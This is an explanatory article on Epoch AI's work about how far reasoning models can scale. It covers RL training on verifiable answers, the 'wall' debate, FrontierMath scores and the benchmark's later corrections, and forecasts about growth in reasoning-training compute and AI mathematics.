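# Epoch AI's analyses of how far reasoning models can scale

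## Reasoning models, the compute they use, and the claim that AI was hitting a wall

A reasoning model is a language model that has gone through a special stage of training to work through problems in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. Both did far better than earlier models at mathematics, science and programming, and both used computing power in new ways. In 2025, AI forecasters began to argue about how much further those methods could go.

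Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that measures trends in AI, took up the question early. Its staff estimate how much computation goes into new models, track spending and chips, and run tests, including FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Several of their pieces on reasoning models came out in *Gradient Updates*, a weekly newsletter that the institute describes as "shorter, more opinionated commentary". The posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. In the best-known piece, *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), the analyst Josh You wrote cautiously that progress "may slow", "perhaps within a year". TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) left out some of this caution and attributed the forecast to research from the institute.

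### Three places to spend compute

Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A developer can spend it in three places.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. By May 2025 the largest training runs had passed 1e26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and nearly all of the compute in a typical run went into pre-training. Reasoning training follows, using reinforcement learning (RL), a method of training by reward, to strengthen whatever led the model to correct solutions to hard problems. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and a longer chain of thought takes more because it has more tokens. A developer pays for the two training stages once per model, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question.

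An example shows how the extra tokens can help. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x. With a short chain of thought, it might square both sides twice to get x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, infer from the missing x³ term that the four roots add up to zero, and answer 0, which is wrong. With a longer chain of thought, it could go on to factor the polynomial into (x² + x − 2)(x² − x − 3), find the roots 1, −2 and approximately 2.30 and −1.30, and check each one in the original equation. Squaring can introduce false solutions, and only x = 1 works, so the answer is 1.

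The general form of this equation, with a letter in place of the 3, comes from a real training run. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows part of an attempt to solve it by an early version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model squares both sides, expands, then stops, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts to go over its steps again.

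In an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett points out that older models like the original GPT-4 soon stopped improving when a user simply asked them to think for longer. Models need reasoning training to benefit much from the extra tokens.

### How a model learns from correct answers

DeepSeek published its method, which is why most explanations start there. It is outcome-based, meaning that only the final answer earns a reward. (DeepSeek added a small reward for laying the answer out in the right format.) One round goes like this:

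1. The model writes a batch of solutions to the same problem, say sixteen, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the token sequences in the successful solutions become more probable and those in the failures less so.

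DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each solution by subtracting the batch's average reward from the solution's own and dividing by the standard deviation. Correct solutions therefore get more weight when they are rarer. If four of the sixteen solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

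If all sixteen fail, though, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a critical challenge for difficult questions, and notes that one standard method discards questions on which no attempt succeeds. Developers therefore need many problems that have known answers and lie near the edge of what the model can already do. Josh You mentions that a shortage of suitable problems could stall the growth of reasoning training even if developers have plenty of chips.

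The gains were still large. During RL, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. Its solutions also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. This makes it hard to credit the gains to training alone, because models with more reasoning training also tend to use more inference compute.

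The method depends on results being easy to check. Barnett contrasts a mathematical proof, which software can verify automatically, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt takes minutes and yields a single bit of feedback. He argues that video editing is closer to the dishwasher task because judging an edit takes an expert's time.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

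Charts of reasoning models usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by ten. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy rising smoothly on such an axis in two panels, one for training and one for thinking time. The progress is steady in a sense, but readers can easily miss how much more compute each step takes.

A straight line on this kind of chart has the formula

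score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Suppose b is 10 and a model scores 40% with one unit of compute. It needs 10 units for 50%, 100 for 60% and 1,000 for 70%. Each equal gain costs ten times more than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, makes the same point about tokens, and adds that the industry generally regards this as good scaling behaviour. He also observes that the line has to bend somewhere, because no score can exceed 100%.

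How encouraging such a line is depends on how much compute a developer already uses. If reasoning training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase barely raises the total, and a hundredfold increase only doubles it. After another tenfold increase, reasoning training uses as much compute as ten pre-training runs. Inference has no similar early stage in which scaling adds little to the total, at least for a company with many users, because using ten times as many tokens makes every answer cost ten times as much.

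"How far can reasoning scale?" therefore covers two questions that people often confuse. The first is how far developers can expand reasoning training before they run short of chips, money or problems. The second is how much better a finished model gets by thinking longer, and at what price per answer. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *o1* (2024), was talking about the second when he hoped for models that would think for "hours, days, even weeks". You's essay is about the first. A slowdown in the growth of reasoning training would not by itself stop anyone from letting a model think longer.

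### The argument over the wall

The phrase goes back to Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, who published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. He argued that without a change of architecture, more data and compute would not stop language models from making things up or give them a grasp of abstraction. Prominent people in the field mocked the article. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was among those who replied that there was no wall.

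Opinion about AI progress grew more pessimistic in November 2024. Marcus's *CONFIRMED* cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who complained that adding chips no longer made models more intelligent, and a trade journalist's report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed slowing gains. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* cited a more authoritative source, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, who had told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off.

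Then came o3. On December 20, 2024 OpenAI and the ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, announced its scores. The puzzles are easy for people and test whether a system can adapt to a task it has not met before. GPT-4o had managed 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. (The second figure also illustrates the logarithmic axis: the extra 12 points took the estimated retail cost from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle.)

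In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, argued that earlier language models fetch and apply stored routines and cannot adapt to novelty, and that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough because it could adapt, but he did not think it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 worked by searching through many possible chains of thought with a second model to judge them, and wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything". OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, describes o1 as "just" a language model trained with RL and o3 as the product of more RL. Chollet said he was speculating about the mechanism, whereas OpenAI was describing its own model, so the safer reading is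 that o3 came from scaling up a different stage of training, with no new architecture.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from this that everyone who had said scaling was hitting a wall was wrong, The Decoder reports. He was more careful in a longer passage that Willison (2024) quotes. There he wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors did. But scaling as a whole was continuing, and one now had to count the compute a model uses after training as well. Benjamin Todd similarly argued in *Teaching AI to reason* that AI was entering a new paradigm while many people were declaring a plateau.

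Marcus was unimpressed by the puzzle results. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected that nobody had tested a version without that training, which would have been a fairer comparison with people. It's a good objection, and Chollet agreed that the missing test mattered. By February 2025 Marcus had conceded some other points. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accepts that longer thinking is "the next big thing" and will help for a while on some problems, but he doubts that it will carry over from mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, to the open-ended world. He also admitted, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that he had not foreseen in his 2022 article how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research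 might work.

Clark and Marcus agreed more about the facts of pre-training than their tone suggests. Clark had conceded that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and Marcus later described the target of his 2022 article as "pure pretraining scaling" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

### Three claims under one word

"Wall" can mean at least three things:

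- (a) Larger pre-training runs bring too little improvement.
- (b) The growth of reasoning training must soon meet the limit of total compute.
- (c) Language models cannot generalise beyond their training, whatever the compute.

The claim about pre-training had some evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model by the standards of February 2025, disappointed many people, and GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 had. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another explanation. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP, the next step in the old GPT sequence, would have used about half of them for three months. Reasoning training offered comparable gains for far less compute. A company with that choice would put off the giant run even if it expected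 the run to work, so the absence of bigger models in 2025 is weak evidence about the returns to making them.

You's claim about total compute is much less gloomy than the word "wall" suggests. He thought reasoning training worked and had room to grow. But he argued that if its compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it apparently had between o1 and o3, it would soon catch up with the largest training runs and could then grow only as fast as they do. Citing o3's scores does not rebut this argument. If anything, the better reasoning training works, the faster companies will expand it and the sooner they will reach the limit.

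LeCun makes the claim about generalisation. He had dismissed Marcus's wall, but by 2025 he was one of the best-known critics of language models. In March of that year, on Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), he said of scaling, "I don't know if I would call it a wall", and spoke of diminishing returns. His deeper complaint was that writing out many candidate answers and picking the best is an inefficient way to reason, though he said a chain of thought helps a little. People, he said, plan with mental models of a situation, without words. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) argue that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet, and that it produces nonsense outside that range. In April 2026, LeCun still saw the approach as essentially a dead end for human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In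 lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

LeCun's claim that scaling alone will not produce human-level AI is a long-range forecast that no single benchmark can settle. He also made a much stronger claim on the podcast, that language models are "incapable of inventing new things", which one good counterexample could refute. He counts systems that generate and select candidates as "no longer pure LLMs", and on that definition a success by such a system would not count against him. But his claim would then be about a kind of model that the leading companies had already moved beyond. LeCun grants that a system can run and check its own output when that output is a program or a mathematical proof. Mathematics is therefore the field where reasoning training should do best, and where a new result is hardest to explain away as retrieval.

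## The FrontierMath scores of o3 and o4-mini, and AI mathematics since

FrontierMath is useful here because expert mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark and did not publish them, so the solutions should not be in a model's training data. It originally had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the models of the time solved less than 2% of it.

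### How the test works

The model gets one problem at a time and a tool for running Python code. It can reason and compute until its token budget runs out. It answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the result, often an integer or an exact symbolic expression, which a program checks. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit for the working. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) cautions that the scores reflect mathematical ability with a computer, which is different from ability with pen and paper.

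Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so blind guesses are almost never right. But a model that makes an educated guess, by extrapolating a pattern it spots in some numerical results, gets the same point as one that could prove the pattern holds.

The budget is now 1,000,000 tokens, covering both input and output, and the model must answer after using 660,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. Epoch keeps twelve problems public as samples and tests models on the rest. In the original version, it tested them on 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

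### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, along with the ARC-AGI results, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. OpenAI had run the test itself, on a pre-release model and apparently with a lot of compute per problem. The announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one above 25%, but people remember the higher one.

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results on April 18. In a press article, *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) put o3 at about 10% and o4-mini between 15% and 19%. Users can choose how much reasoning o4-mini does, and Epoch scored it at 19% on the medium setting. Crouse's range is weak evidence of a difference between settings, since a score near 17% on 290 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points. Epoch later scored GPT-5 at 25% on medium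 and 27% on high.

Epoch AI's score for o3 was 15 points lower than OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts) or more compute per problem. OpenAI also used a November 2024 version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290 private problems from a February 2025 version. The newer set was harder, with 40% of its problems in Tier 3, compared with 25% before.

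The change of problems can't easily explain the whole drop, though. A quarter of 180 is 45. If the newer set had kept all 45 problems that o3 solved, and o3 had failed every problem Epoch added, the model would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%.

The model had also changed. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying that the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. Most likely, the December score shows what OpenAI could get from an early o3 with few limits on cost, and the April score shows what a customer could get. Both may be accurate, but anyone who compared the December score with ordinary scores for older models would have overestimated how much the product had improved.

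### OpenAI's access to the problems

A less innocent possible explanation was that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but few people knew this until the day it announced o3. The story broke in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Gary Marcus, whom the headline quotes, wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material, even indirectly.

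Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for 250 and would receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch also conceded that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, which it had failed to do.

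A verbal promise is weak protection, so results on problems that OpenAI has not seen are better evidence. The best ones come from Tier 4, where OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and Epoch holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-back problems (50%). The numbers are small and the held-back problems may be easier, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern. Models from Google and Anthropic, which have no access to the private problems, have also scored close to OpenAI's.

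This evidence makes it hard to believe that leaked answers drove the later progress. It can't settle what happened with o3 in December 2024, because that involved a different model and different problems.

### The comparison with human teams

A score of 19% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so Epoch held a competition at MIT for about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not consult generative AI.

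| | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 22% |
| All teams combined | 35% |

The combined figure counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. o4-mini solved 5 problems, and the average team solved about 4.4. At least one team also solved each problem that o4-mini did. o4-mini was much faster, taking 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

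Neither the participants nor the problems were representative. Most participants came from the Boston area, where Epoch AI notes that experts in analysis are scarce. Most teams were about half undergraduates, and none had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). Epoch picked problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants, which favoured the humans. It did this because it wanted to compare reasoning and knew that models would win easily on breadth of knowledge. On the other hand, 70% of the competition problems were from Tier 3, against 40% in the full benchmark.

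Epoch tried to correct for the difficulty by reweighting the results to match the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. But it also raised o4-mini's score to about 37%, roughly twice the 19% it scored when tested on the full benchmark. Since o4-mini is the only contestant whose full-benchmark score is known, this error gives little confidence in the human estimates. Epoch's preferred human baseline of 30–50% is better read as an informed guess.

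The same article predicted that AI would probably be unambiguously above that range by the end of 2025. The prediction was a little early, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, well inside the range.

### An apparent ceiling, and the errors behind it

In October 2025 Epoch examined how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve. It ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 thirty-two times and counted the problems that the model solved at least once. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run on average, 35% in at least one of two runs, and 46% in at least one of thirty-two. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the last, and the final doubling added only 1.5 points. Pooling every run of every model that Epoch had on file brought the total to 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's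 models* (2025) estimated that repeating all these runs indefinitely would still leave the total below 70%.

That looks like a limit, at least on what the same models can gain from more attempts. The estimate allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed generous at the time because Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

The true figure was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checking, Epoch released a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

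A good part of the apparent ceiling in the October result was probably a defect in the test. At that point, 125 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had not been solved by any model. The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, and a model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. However, the unsolved problems and the faulty ones need not be the same, and some faults may not have affected the scoring.

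It also means that scores on the two versions aren't comparable. If every fault had cost a model its point, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI's *o4-mini* now gives that model 36% on what appears to be the corrected Tiers 1–3, about twice its old score, though the larger token budget or a different thinking setting may account for some of the increase. A chart that puts an old 19% next to a new 87% therefore exaggerates the progress. Our World in Data's chart uses data from January 2026, so it covers only the original version.

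### Tier 4, from 13% to 98%

The trend in scores within each version is fairly clear. The table below lists the scores on the private Tier 4 problems and the version used for each.

| Model | Date | Version | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 1 | 13% (6 of 48) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 1 | 31% (15 of 48) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 | 88% (36 of 41) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | 97.6% (40 of 41) |

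GPT-5 Pro led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a margin that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* rightly calls statistically insignificant. GPT-5.2 Pro improved more substantially on the previous best of 19%, solving four problems that no model had solved before. The final score, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, leaves one problem unsolved.

The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems have commented on some of the solutions, and their remarks are more informative than the percentages. Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, proposed a harder version of his problem after GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, and the model solved that too. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid, but they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The number theorist Ken Ono generally liked a solution to his problem, though he thought its written explanation lacked some rigour. Another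 author suspected that models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he tried to prove it in his own research, he found that the truth was subtler.

These comments date from January 2026 and point to a limit of the benchmark, which scores models on correct answers, while mathematicians mostly want proofs. With FrontierMath nearly used up, Epoch launched a successor on September 1, 2026 that avoids this problem. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

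By then, mathematicians were using AI in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of acknowledgments in new preprints mentioned AI in April 2026. In August, 25% mentioned it and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Barnett's prediction

In early 2025, when the best public scores on FrontierMath were still low, Matthew Barnett estimated in his essay for Epoch AI that there was a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems on its own. By his definition, the AI would have 30 days to prove or disprove any given mathematical statement, and its average success rate would have to exceed what any individual mathematician could achieve in the same time.

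Barnett's main reason was that software can check proofs automatically with little compute, which lets a model learn from huge numbers of attempts written in parallel. He compared the situation to the years before DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, when more compute brought progress that surprised most forecasters. He expected slower progress with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating a computer, and thought reliable ones would arrive "significantly later". His reasons were that most office work, such as video editing, is hard to check and that much of the skill in it is not written down.

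The half about mathematics has done very well. In September 2026 OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers. In one, GPT-6 Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, but because a computer can check Lean proofs, the Lean community was able to certify it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

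Strictly speaking, the proof does not fulfil the prediction. Barnett specified an AI working autonomously, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The forecast also concerns an average over arbitrary statements, which one theorem can't establish. Nobody has yet given an AI and the best mathematicians the same broad sample of statements and 30 days to work on them. But mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and with a year still to go, a probability of 3 in 5 looks too low.

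The half of Barnett's prediction that concerns agents is harder to assess. In one announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use that awards partial credit) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (a test of professional work). Barnett expected this order, but the scores support his prediction only roughly. Benchmark designers can make their tests as hard as they like, so percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable.

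Agents have improved most clearly at programming, where tests can often check the result automatically. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task a model can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. o4-mini scored 1 hour 17 minutes, and the best score Epoch AI now lists is 17 hours 25 minutes. This progress fits Barnett's explanation, since he had put standard programming challenges on the easy side of his line.

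Office work is the real test of Barnett's prediction. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models on simulated projects lasting several weeks with thousands of source files, found that Astra was better than its predecessor at analysis but worse at presentation. Reliable substitutes for office workers had not arrived by then, so Barnett was right that mathematics would come first. But it is doubtful that the delay will be as long as he implied. Astra scored more than twice as high on AutomationBench as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 18.1%.

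## The May 2025 forecast that growth in reasoning training would slow

The forecast that Josh You published with Epoch AI in May 2025 was mainly about the compute that developers put into reasoning training, whereas Barnett's was about what AI would be able to do. OpenAI apparently used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 only four months after o1. That rate is equivalent to a thousandfold a year, while the compute frontier (the total compute of the largest training runs) was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is only one part of a training run, so it could not keep growing that much faster than the frontier for long. Josh You expected it to catch up with the frontier in about a year and then grow only as fast as the frontier does.

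The tenfold figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 livestream, which plots scores on the AIME competition against training compute. The presenters did not explain which compute they meant. Josh You inferred that the chart leaves out pre-training, because the earliest version of o1 shown used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with so little total training would probably have scored much lower. The inference seems sound, but the resulting growth rate is based on just two models.

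### How much compute reasoning training was using

The date of the crossing also depends on how far reasoning training started below the frontier. OpenAI had not published that, so Josh You looked at three models whose developers had revealed more.

| Model | Developer | RL compute | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 6e23 FLOP | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% |
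| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% |

The R1 figure comes from Ege Erdil, who estimated in an earlier issue of the newsletter that DeepSeek had generated about 2 trillion tokens at a cost of around $1 million. Josh You worked out the Phi-4 figure himself. Microsoft's report describes 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, which makes 46,080 solutions. At a guessed 10,000 tokens each, that is about 460 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total for the 14-billion-parameter model is about 4e19 FLOP.

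The two smaller figures are poor guides to OpenAI's spending. Before the RL stage, Nvidia and Microsoft had trained their models on worked solutions written by other reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia, o3-mini for Microsoft), so they cheaply acquired reasoning ability that other companies had paid to develop. R1 is a better comparison because its benchmark scores were close to o1's. But o1 is probably a larger model, which would make each token require more compute, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek or OpenAI trained more efficiently.

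He also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Amodei added that companies were hurrying to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. At DeepSeek's pre-training cost per FLOP, 1e26 FLOP would cost about $200 million, so Amodei's remark suggests that all the companies were still well below the frontier. But Amodei may have meant the sums only as an illustration, and he presumably had to guess what other companies were spending.

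You concluded that reasoning training was probably less than three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

### When the two curves meet

Take R1's 6e23 FLOP as the starting point and 1e26 as the frontier. (Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level.) The ratio is about 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. If reasoning training grows tenfold every m months, the time until it catches up is

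months = log₁₀(frontier ÷ reasoning compute) ÷ (1/m − 0.05),

where 0.05 is the monthly growth of the frontier in orders of magnitude, at fourfold a year. With m = 4 the gap narrows by 0.2 a month and closes in about 11 months. You allowed for anything from 3 to 5 months per tenfold step, which gives about 8 or 15 months.

The estimated starting point could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but at the central growth rate that would shift the date when reasoning training catches up with the frontier by only five months. If o3 was already at 6e24 FLOP, ten times R1's level, the gap closes in 6 months. If it was three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the gap closes in 15 months. A fairly confident forecast was possible from such thin data because, at this growth rate, the gap closes within a year or so from almost any plausible starting point.

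After that, further growth in reasoning training requires large increases in total compute. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and holds it fixed. It shows how a tenfold increase in reasoning training changes the total, and how long a developer would take to reach that total if its training compute grew fourfold a year.

| Reasoning training before the step | Total training compute rises by a factor of | Time needed |
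|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | under 1 month |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 1 | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 10 | 9.2 | 19 months |

The 5.5 is the ratio of 11 units (1 + 10) to 2 units (1 + 1). So a step that had taken OpenAI four months would take more than a year once the two stages were equal. Reasoning training would grow much more slowly than before, but still several-fold a year.

### From compute to performance

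You's forecast of a slowdown within about a year applied to growth in compute. He thought only that improvements in performance might slow at some point afterwards. TechRepublic's headline applied the one-year deadline to the models' progress instead.

Progress in reasoning models can slow earlier or later than growth in their training compute, and Josh You gave reasons for both possibilities. Most of the progress so far might have come from better data or algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed. But suitable problems might run short, and nobody knew how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to other tasks. Research adds to the cost as well, since finding the right problems and rewards may take many experiments beyond the final training run.

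Later work for Epoch bears on two of these worries. Developers now train models in RL environments, simulated settings such as a software project with tests, where a model can act and a program can grade the result. Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the leading labs train, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Anthropic evidently thinks money can fix the shortage of problems. It is harder to say whether the supply of problems can keep pace with the supply of chips.

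In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went on final training runs. The share was 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These figures cover all kinds of models, so they can't show whether reasoning training needs unusually many experiments.

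They do make You's limit look less strict, though. A company that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could double its largest run without buying more chips if it ran fewer experiments.

### Whether compute growth slowed

The first sign of convergence came in July 2025, two months after the forecast, when xAI launched Grok 4 with equal spending on pre-training and RL. TBPN Digest (2025) called this a first in the industry. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company used ten times as much RL compute as it had for Grok 3. Grok 3 had come out five months earlier, so xAI was scaling at roughly the pace assumed in You's forecast, and it reached equal spending sooner than his central figures imply. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. Another tenfold increase in RL spending, with pre-training held fixed, would have raised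 that to about $2.7 billion.

The same spending yields fewer FLOP in RL than in pre-training, because much of the chips' time in RL goes to generating solutions token by token, which uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that RL gets 5–20% of a chip's peak speed and pre-training 15–35% (their appendix has an even lower range for RL). At the midpoints of these ranges, Grok 4's RL stage would have used about half as many FLOP as its pre-training. But spending is the more relevant measure for an argument about limited budgets, because a chip running RL is unavailable for anything else.

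The picture is less clear for GPT-5, released that August. Epoch estimates its training compute at a median of 5e25 FLOP, with RL using anywhere from 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would have not quite doubled total training compute at the low end of that range, and multiplied it by seven at the high end.

GPT-5 also exposed a weakness in You's picture, because OpenAI probably trained it with less total compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice with hypothetical figures. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the stages that follow. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is rough and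 varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good training data was scarce, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors.

Josh You compared reasoning training with the largest training runs to date, but the best models often came from smaller runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A developer whose reasoning training had caught up with its pre-training could therefore still have room to grow by moving to a larger run.

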